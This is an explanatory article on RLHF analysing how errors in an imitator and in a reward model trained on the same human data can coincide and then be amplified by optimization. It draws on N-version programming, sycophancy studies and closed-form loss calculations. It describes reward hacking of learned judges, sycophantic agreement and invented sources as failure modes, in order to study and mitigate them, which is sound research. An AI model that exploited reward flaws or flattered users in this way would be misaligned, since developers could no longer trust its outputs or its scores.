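# Correlated errors between an imitator and a reward model learned from the same human data

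## What are the imitator and the reward model, and when are their errors correlated?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on texts that people wrote and on people's judgments about which of several texts is better. Developers use the texts to train an imitator, a model that produces what a person might have written. They use the judgments to train a reward model, which scores any response. They then adjust the imitator so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it began. Both models are approximations. If both are wrong about the same responses, the reward model cannot correct the imitator on those responses, and optimization can amplify the mistake.

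### From human data to an optimized policy

A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The pipeline starts from the trusted policy τ, the distribution of responses that the human demonstrators would give. Nobody can write τ down, and developers have only samples from it, the demonstrations. They take the backbone, a network that has already learned to predict large amounts of web text, and train it further on these samples. This supervised fine-tuning produces the imitator, π₀.

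*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a full account of one such pipeline, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The contractors also ranked model responses, four to nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. To build the reward model r̂, the team took a fine-tuned model, removed its last layer, and trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and a response.

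Rankings contain no scores, so this training needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a latent score s, and that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(s(y₁) − s(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A one-point gap then means a 73% chance of preference, and a two-point gap 88%. For each pair in the data, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other, training minimizes

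loss = −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)).

The loss is 0.13 if r̂ scores the preferred response two points higher than the other response, and 2.13 if r̂ scores it two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a constant doesn't change the final policy either.

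The last step joins the two models. Developers look for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r̂(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

the expected learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from the imitator, a measure of how far π departs from π₀. A smaller β means harder optimization. (Conventions differ: in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), β is the inverse quantity, and a larger value weakens the penalty.) The problem has an exact solution:

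π̂(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π̂ back into the objective, which becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π̂). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π̂. Real training only approaches this policy, by sampling responses and raising the probability of those that score well.

Suppose a user asks when a small-town bridge opened, and only three responses are possible.

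| Response | π₀ | r̂ | π₀·exp(r̂) | π̂ at β = 1 | π̂ at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the correct year | 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| B: an admission of not knowing | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| C: a wrong year, with confident invented detail | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

At β = 1, each point of reward multiplies a response's weight by e (about 2.7) before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Expected learned reward rises from 0.90 under the imitator to 1.38, with a KL divergence from the imitator of 0.23. Halving β squares the multipliers, and response C, the imitator's least likely answer, then makes up nearly three quarters of the output.

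### How far current training keeps the penalty

Developers' use of the KL term varies with the kind of reward. Many have dropped it where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of efforts to replicate that reasoning model, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO and MiMo among the projects that omit the term, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that keep it. The open model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) used a KL coefficient of 0.1. Its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), omitted the term, and its developers saw no overoptimization from doing so. About a fifth of the prompts in that run were general chat, which a language model judged, so the finding rests mostly on checkable tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the term but varies its strength by domain, because a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

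In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn that when the score comes from a trained reward model or a language-model judge, dropping the KL penalty invites reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward. Keeping the penalty may not help much. In one experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, with KL weights from zero to 0.1. Every policy hacked the judge to a similar degree, according to a stronger judge that was not used in training.

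Some pipelines avoid the problem by training no reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes one that used only programmatic checks. Others still need a reward model, such as the eight-stage Amazon pipeline that Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rufus-Air*. It ends with RLHF, which they placed last because its reward is the easiest to game. The imitator still affects training when a developer sets β to zero. The closed form no longer applies, but training still starts from π₀ and can reinforce only responses that the current policy samples.

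### The two errors

The imitation error of a response is

δ(y) = log π₀(y)/τ(y).

δ is positive where the imitator gives a response more often than the human demonstrators would. If the demonstrators would give the wrong year for the bridge 10% of the time and the imitator gives it 20% of the time, then δ(C) = log 2, about 0.69. If the imitator also gave it 10% of the time, δ(C) would be 0, because the demonstrators' own mistakes are part of τ.

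The reward error is

e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y),

where r* is the true reward, what the response is actually worth. Say that C deserves −1 and that the scores of A and B are right. The reward model gives C a 2, so e(C) = 3. Since scores have no fixed zero, this number means something only by comparison with the other responses to the same prompt.

In the Bradley-Terry notation, reward error has two parts, e = (r̂ − s) + (s − r*). The first is the reward model's failure to recover the labellers' preferences from limited data. The second is the labellers' failure to prefer what is better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the second: people may rate models more highly for sounding confident, even when the models are wrong. Collecting more comparisons from the same labellers reduces the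 first part but not the second.

In the bridge example, both errors are large on response C. A correlation coefficient is a poor way to detect coincident errors like these. Suppose another prompt has two common responses and a rare one. The trusted policy gives the common ones 49.95% each and the rare one 0.1%, while the imitator gives them 60%, 38% and 2%. The reward errors are −1, +1 and +3, in the same order. On the rare response δ is log 20, so both errors are about 3. Yet the correlation between δ and e is −0.88 when responses are weighted by the trusted policy and −0.05 when they are weighted by the imitator. The average imitation error is also small, with KL(π₀‖τ) only 0.07. Calling the two errors "uncorrelated" is therefore meaningful only for a stated distribution over responses, and even then both models can fail badly on the same rare response.

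### What the two models share

In the InstructGPT pipeline, the imitator and the reward model had almost everything in common. The same contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the responses, and the prompts for both came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors themselves. Most of the ranked responses came from fine-tuned imitators. The reward model also started from a fine-tuned imitator, so it had already been pretrained on web text and trained on the demonstrations. The reward model influenced the imitator too, because Ouyang and colleagues used its scores to choose which version of the imitator to keep. This selection could carry any style that the reward model overrated directly into π₀.

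They also tested how far a reward model depends on particular labellers by splitting the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group and 72.4% on the training groups, so individual quirks evidently matter little. But the test cannot detect mistakes that all five groups make, and Casper and colleagues point out that mistakes can be correlated across annotators, for example through common misconceptions.

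The imitator and the reward model often share a backbone, sometimes deliberately. Rafailov and colleagues report that developers often start the reward model from the fine-tuned imitator. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, recommend a reward model of the same lineage as the policy because they found that performance after RLHF can fall significantly otherwise. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has no separate reward model. The developer trains one network, π, on the comparisons, and the implied reward is β·log π(y)/π₀(y), up to a constant, so its scores are always relative to the imitator, π₀.

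An imitator and a reward model may share tendencies even when they have different backbones. In Rufus-Air, the policy comes from GLM-4.5-Air and the reward model from Qwen3-8B, which were made by different developers. But Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on public datasets that include responses written by other Qwen3 models, so the imitator could have picked up some of the Qwen3 family's tendencies.

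### Three relations between errors

The relation between δ and e is easy to confuse with two others, which have larger literatures and call for different measurements.

One of these is the relation between the reward model's error e and the true reward r*, that is, whether the reward model is more wrong about bad responses than about good ones. A researcher can study this with a reward model and a trusted source of true scores, without measuring the imitator's errors. For example, if a reward model overrates bad answers in general but the imitator produces them exactly as often as people do, then e depends on r* even though the imitator's error δ is zero everywhere.

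The other relation is between the errors of two reward models. It matters when someone averages several reward models or, as Casper and colleagues suggest, treats their disagreement as a warning sign. Agreement between reward models is little evidence about δ. Five reward models could all overrate the same confident tone, which averaging would not fix, while the imitator used that tone no more than the demonstrators did. Five reward models could also err in different ways while one of them closely matched the imitator's errors, which would matter if a developer used that one alone.

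### Why independence would be convenient

A designer would like δ and e to be independent because each could then be measured alone. Suppose one audit finds that the imitator badly overweights 2% of responses, and a separate audit finds that the reward model badly overrates 2%, both counted over the same distribution. If the errors are independent, they occur together on 0.04% of responses. If they fall on exactly the same responses, they occur together on 2%, fifty times as many. The two audits would give the same results in both cases.

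Independence also makes the mathematics tractable, because the average of a product becomes the product of the averages, and some published guarantees assume it. Independence is a stronger assumption than zero correlation, which rules out only a linear trend. People who layer safety measures generally hope for the same thing. Casper and colleagues recommend several safeguards "with uncorrelated failure modes", but add that these may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's weaknesses also affect the alternatives.

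If the two errors are not independent, a developer has to examine both on the same responses. For each response, this requires estimating its true value and how often people would have given it. Both estimates are least reliable for unusual responses, which few demonstrators wrote and few labellers ranked.

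## Why would both models be wrong about the same responses?

The simplest reason is that both models have too little data about certain responses. This can make their errors coincide even if separate teams train them on separate data with separate networks. Shared labellers and a shared backbone add to the effect.

### Gaps in the data

Engineers met this problem in N-version programming, where several teams separately write the same program and the majority output is used. Voting removes most errors if the programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs written separately need not fail independently.

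Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x, and pick two programmers at random. Both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)², because the programmers worked separately. Averaged over inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be (E[θ])², where θ is the probability that a program fails on a given input. The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, so the programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with the two conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

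The excess is far larger when failures are rare and concentrated. In another of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no programmer's program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail. A single program then fails on about one input in 5,000. These figures imply that two programs fail together on about six inputs in a million, roughly 145 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. A majority vote needs 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

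Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independence predicts about 126, a figure implied by their test statistic. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. One pair of versions from different universities failed together 325 times, so attending the same university cannot fully explain the shared failures.

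About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem may be harder than others. They also suggest that compilers and testing catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones behind. Something similar could happen to a developer who fixes only the errors that evaluators notice.

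*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents. It reports 429 coincident failures among 48 programs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The paper traces many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, though Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity had caused the shared faults in their experiment. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs to 131, from 387 for a single program.

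An imitator and a reward model differ from two such programs because they learn different tasks. Let θ₁(y) be the probability that training produces an imitator that is badly wrong about response y, and θ₂(y) the same for the reward model. If the two training runs are separate, then

P(both wrong) = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]·E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

Suppose that one response in ten is of an unfamiliar kind. The imitator is badly wrong on 30% of these and 1% of the rest, and the reward model on 40% and 2%. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, both models are badly wrong on 1.2% of all responses, about five times the 0.23% expected if their errors were fully independent. If the reward model instead had trouble with a separate tenth of responses, both would be badly wrong on 0.12%, about half the independent rate.

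The covariance therefore depends on whether demonstrations and comparisons are scarce for the same kinds of prompts. They often will be when the prompts come from one source, as they did for InstructGPT. For example, a language that few customers used would have few demonstrations and few comparisons. The formula describes an average over many possible training runs, so it may not describe a particular pair of models. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs, and the same could be true of the one imitator and one reward model that a developer trains.

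### Habits that demonstrators and labellers share

The people who write demonstrations and the people who rank responses may hold the same misconceptions, and in some pipelines they are the same people. A contractor who believes a popular myth may write it into a demonstration and later cause a reward error by preferring responses that repeat it.

The copied myth is not an imitation error, however, because τ includes the demonstrators' own mistakes. A developer who took expert behaviour as the standard would count it as one. δ is positive only when the imitator makes a mistake more often than the demonstrators do. For example, demonstrators might go along with a user's false claim 10% of the time, mostly when the claim is trivial. If the imitator learns a general tendency to agree and goes along with false claims 25% of the time, δ for agreeing responses as a group is log 2.5, or about 0.92.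 Labellers who like agreement overrate the same responses.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when labellers' preference for sycophantic responses, meaning those that endorse a user's false belief, carries over to the reward model. They sample pairs of agreeing and correcting responses from the imitator and average the log-odds that a labeller prefers the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers correctly and data are unlimited, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when this average is positive. The average reward can therefore be higher for correction even when labellers prefer agreement in most pairs, if they prefer correction strongly enough in a few.

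Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt ranks the responses, since a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the response that repeats it. If they are right, having someone else rank the responses would weaken the link without any change to either model.

### A shared backbone

Fine-tuning data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses. Elsewhere, both models extrapolate from features that the backbone learned in pretraining. As a simplification, suppose that fine-tuning leaves the backbone fixed and trains only a final layer. The backbone turns each response into a list of numbers φ(y), and the reward model computes r̂(y) = w·φ(y) with learned weights w. For any two responses,

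|r̂(y) − r̂(y′)| ≤ ‖w‖·‖φ(y) − φ(y′)‖.

If the backbone gives nearly the same features to a real citation and a plausible invented one, the reward model must give them nearly the same score, unless its weights are very large. An imitator with log-probabilities of the form v·φ(y), up to a constant, must also give them nearly the same log-probability unless v is very large. In practice, fine-tuning also changes the features, so the two models can diverge. A later section covers measurements of how much of the backbone's bias survives in a reward model.

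A shared backbone causes shared errors in a different way from a gap in the data. With separate training runs, the two models' failures on any given response are independent, and they are correlated across responses only because some responses are harder than others. When the models share a backbone, both can inherit a confusion specific to it. The joint failure rate can then exceed even E[θ₁θ₂], the rate expected with separate training runs.

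The available evidence about shared origin mostly concerns models that answer questions or write code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems and simulated majority voting. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. However, two programs from one model share more than an imitator and a reward model do, because the imitator and reward model are fine-tuned differently.

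*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. An imitator and a reward model with different backbones may therefore make the same errors more often than a developer expects, especially if both backbones are good.

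A correlation between errors can also overstate what two models share. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the questions resolve "yes", and two models make forecasts that are independent of each other and of the outcomes, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors still correlate at 0.86. Similarly, when two reward models are compared with a noisy estimate of r*, the noise enters both errors and can inflate their correlation.

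### One network as policy and scorer

The two models share the most when a single network is both the policy and the scorer. Direct preference optimization comes close, because its implied reward, β·log π(y)/π₀(y), is computed from the policy π. If training raises the implied reward of one response by c relative to the others, the odds of that response rise by a factor of exp(c/β). With β = 0.1, an overestimate of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 20. No separate optimization step follows in which another model's estimate could differ.

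*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows that human comparisons may determine little about which responses a policy gives. Its smallest example has three possible responses and two conflicting judgments, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other y₂ to y₁. Neither judgment involves y₃. A policy that splits its probability equally between y₁ and y₂ minimizes the training loss, but so does a policy that always gives y₃, because the loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂.

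An ordinary reward model would have no information about y₃ either, but a developer can inspect it before optimizing against it, or replace it. In direct preference optimization, the policy already acts on any arbitrary extrapolation. In experiments on summarization with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. When the penalty for moving away was weak, the best results often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

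The score here is tied to the error of the trained policy π, while δ is the error of the imitator π₀, which stays fixed as the reference. The two errors are related by log π(y)/τ(y) = δ(y) + log π(y)/π₀(y). If the comparisons leave a response's probability unchanged, its implied reward is the same whether the imitator was right about it or gave it twenty times too much probability, and the final policy keeps that excess.

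The overlap is greater in self-rewarding models, where one language model writes candidate responses, grades them when prompted to act as a judge, and then trains on its own grades. Kim and colleagues studied a simple judge that marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. Under that rule, a model with consistent answers would mark all its own answers correct, however accurate they were. Real judges can do better when an error is easier to spot than to avoid, such as an arithmetic mistake that a second calculation exposes. But checking again may add nothing when the model reliably produces the same false date.

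### Would overestimates meet overweighting?

Shared gaps in the data explain why both models might be badly wrong about the same response, but not why the reward model should overestimate a response that the imitator overweights. In a region without data, either error could have either sign. If the signs were independent coin flips, the average of δ·e would be zero no matter how often large errors fell on the same responses.

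A positive association requires the further assumption that both models mistake some responses for others that people like. In the earlier example of the two citations, if demonstrators would give the real one 10% of the time and the invented one 0.1%, an imitator that cannot tell them apart gives each 5.05% of the time. Its δ is log 50.5, or 3.9, for the invented citation and −0.7 for the real one. A reward model that cannot tell them apart gives both the same score. If that score lies between their true values, the invented citation scores too high and the real one too low, so the two models' errors have the same sign for each citation. A common bias towards simple rules could have a similar effect even if the models shared no data.

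Other assumptions make the correlation negative. A reward model might give low scores to anything unfamiliar, while the imitator gives some probability to odd responses that no demonstrator would write. The imitator would then overweight responses that the reward model underrates, which can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that when a policy starts out favouring a mediocre response, an undeservedly low reward for that response can speed up improvement, because training otherwise stalls there.

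The measurements are mixed. The judges in Kim and colleagues' study overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they shared, and underrated more accurate models. Both effects fit the confusion account. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The average score favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so on most prompts the reward opposed the bias. Choosing the best-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on the prompts where the average favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The researchers instructed a model to produce each kind of response, so the scores show the direction of the reward but cannot be used to estimate δ.

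### The case for weak or negative association

There is also a reason to expect the standard pipeline to make shared errors less likely. Labellers usually rank samples from the imitator, so the reward model has the most data on the responses the imitator is most likely to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes overoptimization in these terms, with the reward model performing well on the imitator's own samples and losing accuracy as training moves the policy away from them.

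Suppose demonstrators would invent a source in 0.1% of responses, while the imitator does so in 2%. Among 30,000 comparisons of two imitator samples each, about 1,200 responses would contain an invented source, compared with 60 if the imitator had matched the demonstrators. The part of the reward error that comes from limited data shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so the imitator's mistake would make that part about 4.5 times smaller for these responses. Response types that the imitator neglects get few labels, so the reward model may be far off on them. On this view, large reward errors go with negative δ, and the ranking stage serves to correct the imitator.

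The second half of the argument comes from Shang and colleagues, who prove that if a reward is wrong only about responses that are sufficiently improbable at the start of training, the resulting policy stays close to the one the true reward would produce. Together with the first half, this suggests that the reward model is inaccurate only where it hardly matters. But the proof applies only when the misjudged responses start with very little total probability, and the limit shrinks exponentially with training time. If features and reward errors have size at most 1, guaranteeing that the two policies stay within 0.01 of each other for one unit of training time requires those responses to start with less than about one millionth of the total probability. For two units, the limit is about 4 in 100 billion.

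Abundant labels also correct only the errors that labellers recognize. If labellers find invented sources convincing, 1,200 examples teach the reward model to overrate them more reliably than 60 would. The 1,200 examples are also scattered over thousands of prompts, so the reward model needs features that distinguish invented sources from real ones, and a shared backbone may not provide them. The labels become outdated as training changes the policy. Ackermann and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons of the imitator's samples, a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly will in general not be the best available one for the policy that training has since produced. The argument from labelled samples is therefore strongest at the start of optimization, for visible mistakes that labellers recognize.

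It has no force when the reward comes from demonstrations alone. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what people did, on the assumption that they tend to choose what is good. In a standard version, demonstrators give response y with probability proportional to exp(r*(y)/α), where a smaller α means more consistent choices. Then r* equals α·log τ up to a constant. A developer who fits this model to the demonstrations, with the same kind of network and the same training as the imitator, obtains r̂ = α·log π₀ up to a constant. Subtracting one from the other gives

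e(y) = α·δ(y) + constant.

The reward model's error is now α times the imitator's error in log-probability, so the two errors have a correlation of exactly 1. If an odd response appears five times in the demonstrations by chance, when the demonstrators' true rate implies one, the imitator overweights it fivefold and the reward model overrates it by α·log 5. The responses that most need correcting also have the least data, because demonstrators seldom give them.

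Most RLHF pipelines fall between the two cases. The InstructGPT reward model, for example, learned first from demonstrations and then from rankings. Some inverse reinforcement learning methods also make the two models' errors less correlated. They compare the demonstrations with the policy's own samples and lower the reward for responses the policy produces too often.

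## What does correlation do to the optimized policy?

We can use the closed form π̂(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) to calculate how much coincident errors increase the loss. The calculation is elementary algebra rather than a published theorem, and it assumes that training reaches the closed-form policy exactly. Perfect correlation at most doubles the loss when the errors are moderate and spread over many responses, but coincidence can make the loss hundreds of times larger when the errors are large and fall on rare responses.

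### Before optimization

Suppose a developer checks a reward model against experts' scores for responses that people wrote, and finds that it is right on average. Training will use it to score the imitator's responses, however, and its average error on those is

E_π₀[e] = E_τ[(π₀/τ)·e] = E_τ[e] + Cov_τ(π₀/τ, e).

The first step reweights human responses by how much more or less often the imitator gives them than people do. The second uses the fact that π₀/τ averages 1 under τ. The developer's finding therefore carries over to the imitator only if the covariance is zero. The identity also requires τ to cover π₀, meaning that people sometimes give each response the imitator can give. Human-written responses provide no evidence about the reward error on responses people never give.

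For example, suppose demonstrators split evenly between two kinds of response, and the reward model overrates one kind by 5 points and underrates the other by 5, so its average error on human responses is zero. If the imitator gives the overrated kind 60% of the time, the reward model's average error on the imitator's responses is 1 point. Yet KL(τ‖π₀) is only 0.02, which would usually count as accurate imitation.

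Long responses add to the difficulty, because small errors accumulate from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) restates a bound on the difference in average −log π₀ between real text and the model's own text. The bound becomes vacuous even when the imitation error per token is as small as one divided by the length of the text, so it does not establish whether the difference is large or small. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured the difference for models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the average was higher on the models' own text than on human text, by an amount that grew with the length of the text.

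For prose, the gap shrank only slightly with model size, roughly as size to the power −0.05, or about 3% per doubling. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, or 19% per doubling. Instruction tuning reduced the average on the models' own text, and in the largest models it overshot. The covariance identity holds for any function of the response, including −log π₀. Cao and colleagues did not measure reward error, but their results show that an average over human text can be a poor guide to the same average over an imitator's text.

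### How the two errors combine

The natural benchmark for the optimized policy is the policy that the same procedure would produce if both models were perfect. This ideal policy is π°(y) ∝ τ(y)·exp(r*(y)/β). Dividing one closed form by the other gives

π̂(y)/π°(y) ∝ (π₀(y)/τ(y))·exp((r̂(y) − r*(y))/β) = exp(δ(y) + e(y)/β).

The errors add in the exponent, so their effects on probability multiply. If the imitator overweights a response tenfold and the reward error boosts it a hundredfold, the response ends up a thousand times too likely compared with one with no errors. In the earlier case of a reward inferred from demonstrations, where e = α·δ up to a constant, the combined error is (1 + α/β)·δ. At β = α, a fivefold excess becomes 25-fold. A reward error proportional to log-likelihood would similarly exaggerate all of the imitator's preferences.

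Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the imitator is the prior distribution over responses and exp(r̂/β) is the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same interpretation to rewards from people and from automatic checks. δ is then an error in the log of the prior, and e/β is an error in the log of the evidence. Sound evidence can correct a bad prior, but if the evidence has the same error as the prior, the update counts that error twice.

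*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible example. When asked for the greatest thing ever, Gemma language models favour words such as "love" more than Llama models do, and so do reward models built on Gemma. The comparison is between two model families, not between models and people, so neither tendency is necessarily an error.

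To put a number on the damage, let J(π) be the objective that a developer with perfect models would maximize, E_π[r*] − β·KL(π‖τ). The substitution that confirmed the closed form earlier now gives, for any policy π,

J(π) = β·log Z° − β·KL(π‖π°),

where Z° is the constant that normalizes π°. The optimized policy therefore falls short of the ideal policy by exactly β·KL(π̂‖π°). Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, prove the same identity with the imitator as the anchor instead of τ. Their version does not count imitation error as a loss, because the benchmark already includes the imitator's habits.

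Take the bridge question again, where the imitator gives the wrong year 20% of the time instead of 10% and the reward model overrates it by 3 points. Suppose the demonstrators' other answers split between the correct year and an admission of not knowing in the same ratio as the imitator's. At β = 1, the results are:

| Errors present | Share of answers with the wrong year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.9% | 0 |
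| Imitation error only | 4.2% | 0.01 |
| Reward error only | 28% | 0.54 |
| Both | 47% | 1.18 |

The imitation error causes almost no loss by itself, but when the reward error is also present, fixing the imitator would remove more than half of the loss.

### Moderate errors on many responses

Suppose that, across responses drawn from π°, δ and e have a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviations σ_δ and σ_e and correlation ρ. The combined error u = δ + e/β is then also normal, with variance

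s² = σ_δ² + 2ρσ_δσ_e/β + σ_e²/β².

Reweighting by exp(u) raises the mean of u by s² and leaves its variance unchanged. The KL divergence between two such normal distributions is s²/2, so the loss is

½(βσ_δ² + 2ρσ_δσ_e + σ_e²/β).

The first term is the loss from relying on the imitator, which grows with β. The last is the loss from relying on the reward model, which grows as β shrinks. The correlation appears only in the middle term, which does not depend on β. With the standard deviations held fixed, the best choice is β = σ_e/σ_δ, where the loss is σ_δσ_e(1 + ρ). Raising ρ from 0 to 1 therefore doubles the loss at the best β and increases it by a smaller proportion at any other β. At ρ = −1, the loss at the best β is zero because the reward model's errors exactly cancel the imitator's.

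For instance, if σ_δ = 0.5 and σ_e = 1, the best β is 2, where the loss is 0.5 without correlation and 1.0 with full correlation. At β = 0.5, the losses are 1.06 and 1.56. For errors like these, halving the size of either model's errors reduces the loss as much as eliminating a perfect correlation, provided the developer then resets β to its best value.

Some evidence suggests that a normal distribution describes learned reward fairly well for ordinary responses. Bai and colleagues observed that during RLHF, expected learned reward is roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence from the imitator. Korbak and colleagues mention this observation, which the Bayesian account had not explained. A normal distribution would produce this pattern. If learned reward has standard deviation σ_r under the imitator, the closed form gives a gain of σ_r²/β and a divergence of σ_r²/(2β²), so the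 gain is σ_r·√(2·KL). But a good fit for typical responses is not evidence about the far tail, which training seldom samples.

The effect of correlation on the optimized policy can depend on how heavy the error's tail is. In a parallel setting, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence between a goal and a proxy's error matters when the error has a heavy tail, but does not change the kind of outcome when the goal and the error are both normally distributed.

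### Large errors on rare responses

Consider an odd kind of response, say an answer in rhyming verse, that people would give once in a million times and the imitator gives once in a thousand. The reward model overrates it by 5 points and scores everything else correctly. Suppose also that all responses are equally good, so that r* is constant and π° equals τ. At β = 1, the reward error multiplies the weight of verse by e⁵, or about 148, and the optimized policy gives verse with probability

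0.001 × 148.4 / (0.001 × 148.4 + 0.999) = 0.129.

Now suppose the same two errors fall on different kinds of response, each of which people would give one time in a million. The imitator overweights verse, and the reward model overrates answers in the form of a letter. The optimized policy then gives verse about 0.1% of the time and letters about 0.015%. When both errors fall on the same kind of response instead, the combined share rises from 0.11% to 13%, and the loss rises by a factor of more than 200, from 0.0065 to 1.40.

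A developer would get little warning from the usual averages. When both errors fall on verse, KL(τ‖π₀) is 0.001. The average reward error is 0.000005 on human responses and 0.005 on the imitator's, but 0.65 on the optimized policy's. Given the actual standard deviations and correlation, the formula for normally distributed errors predicts a loss of 0.00007, which is about 20,000 times too small. Published theorems, such as those in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), also identify heavy-tailed reward errors as a danger that a KL penalty does not remove.

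The effect of coincidence depends on how hard the developer optimizes:

| β | Combined share when both errors fall on verse | Combined share when the errors fall on verse and letters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.25, the reward error is enough by itself, because it multiplies a response's weight by about 485 million. That figure assumes exact optimization, but real training depends on sampling. Among 500,000 samples from the imitator, a response with a probability of one in a thousand appears about 500 times, while one with a probability of one in a million probably doesn't appear at all. In practice, training may find the reward model's error only because the imitator's error makes the response likely enough to be sampled.

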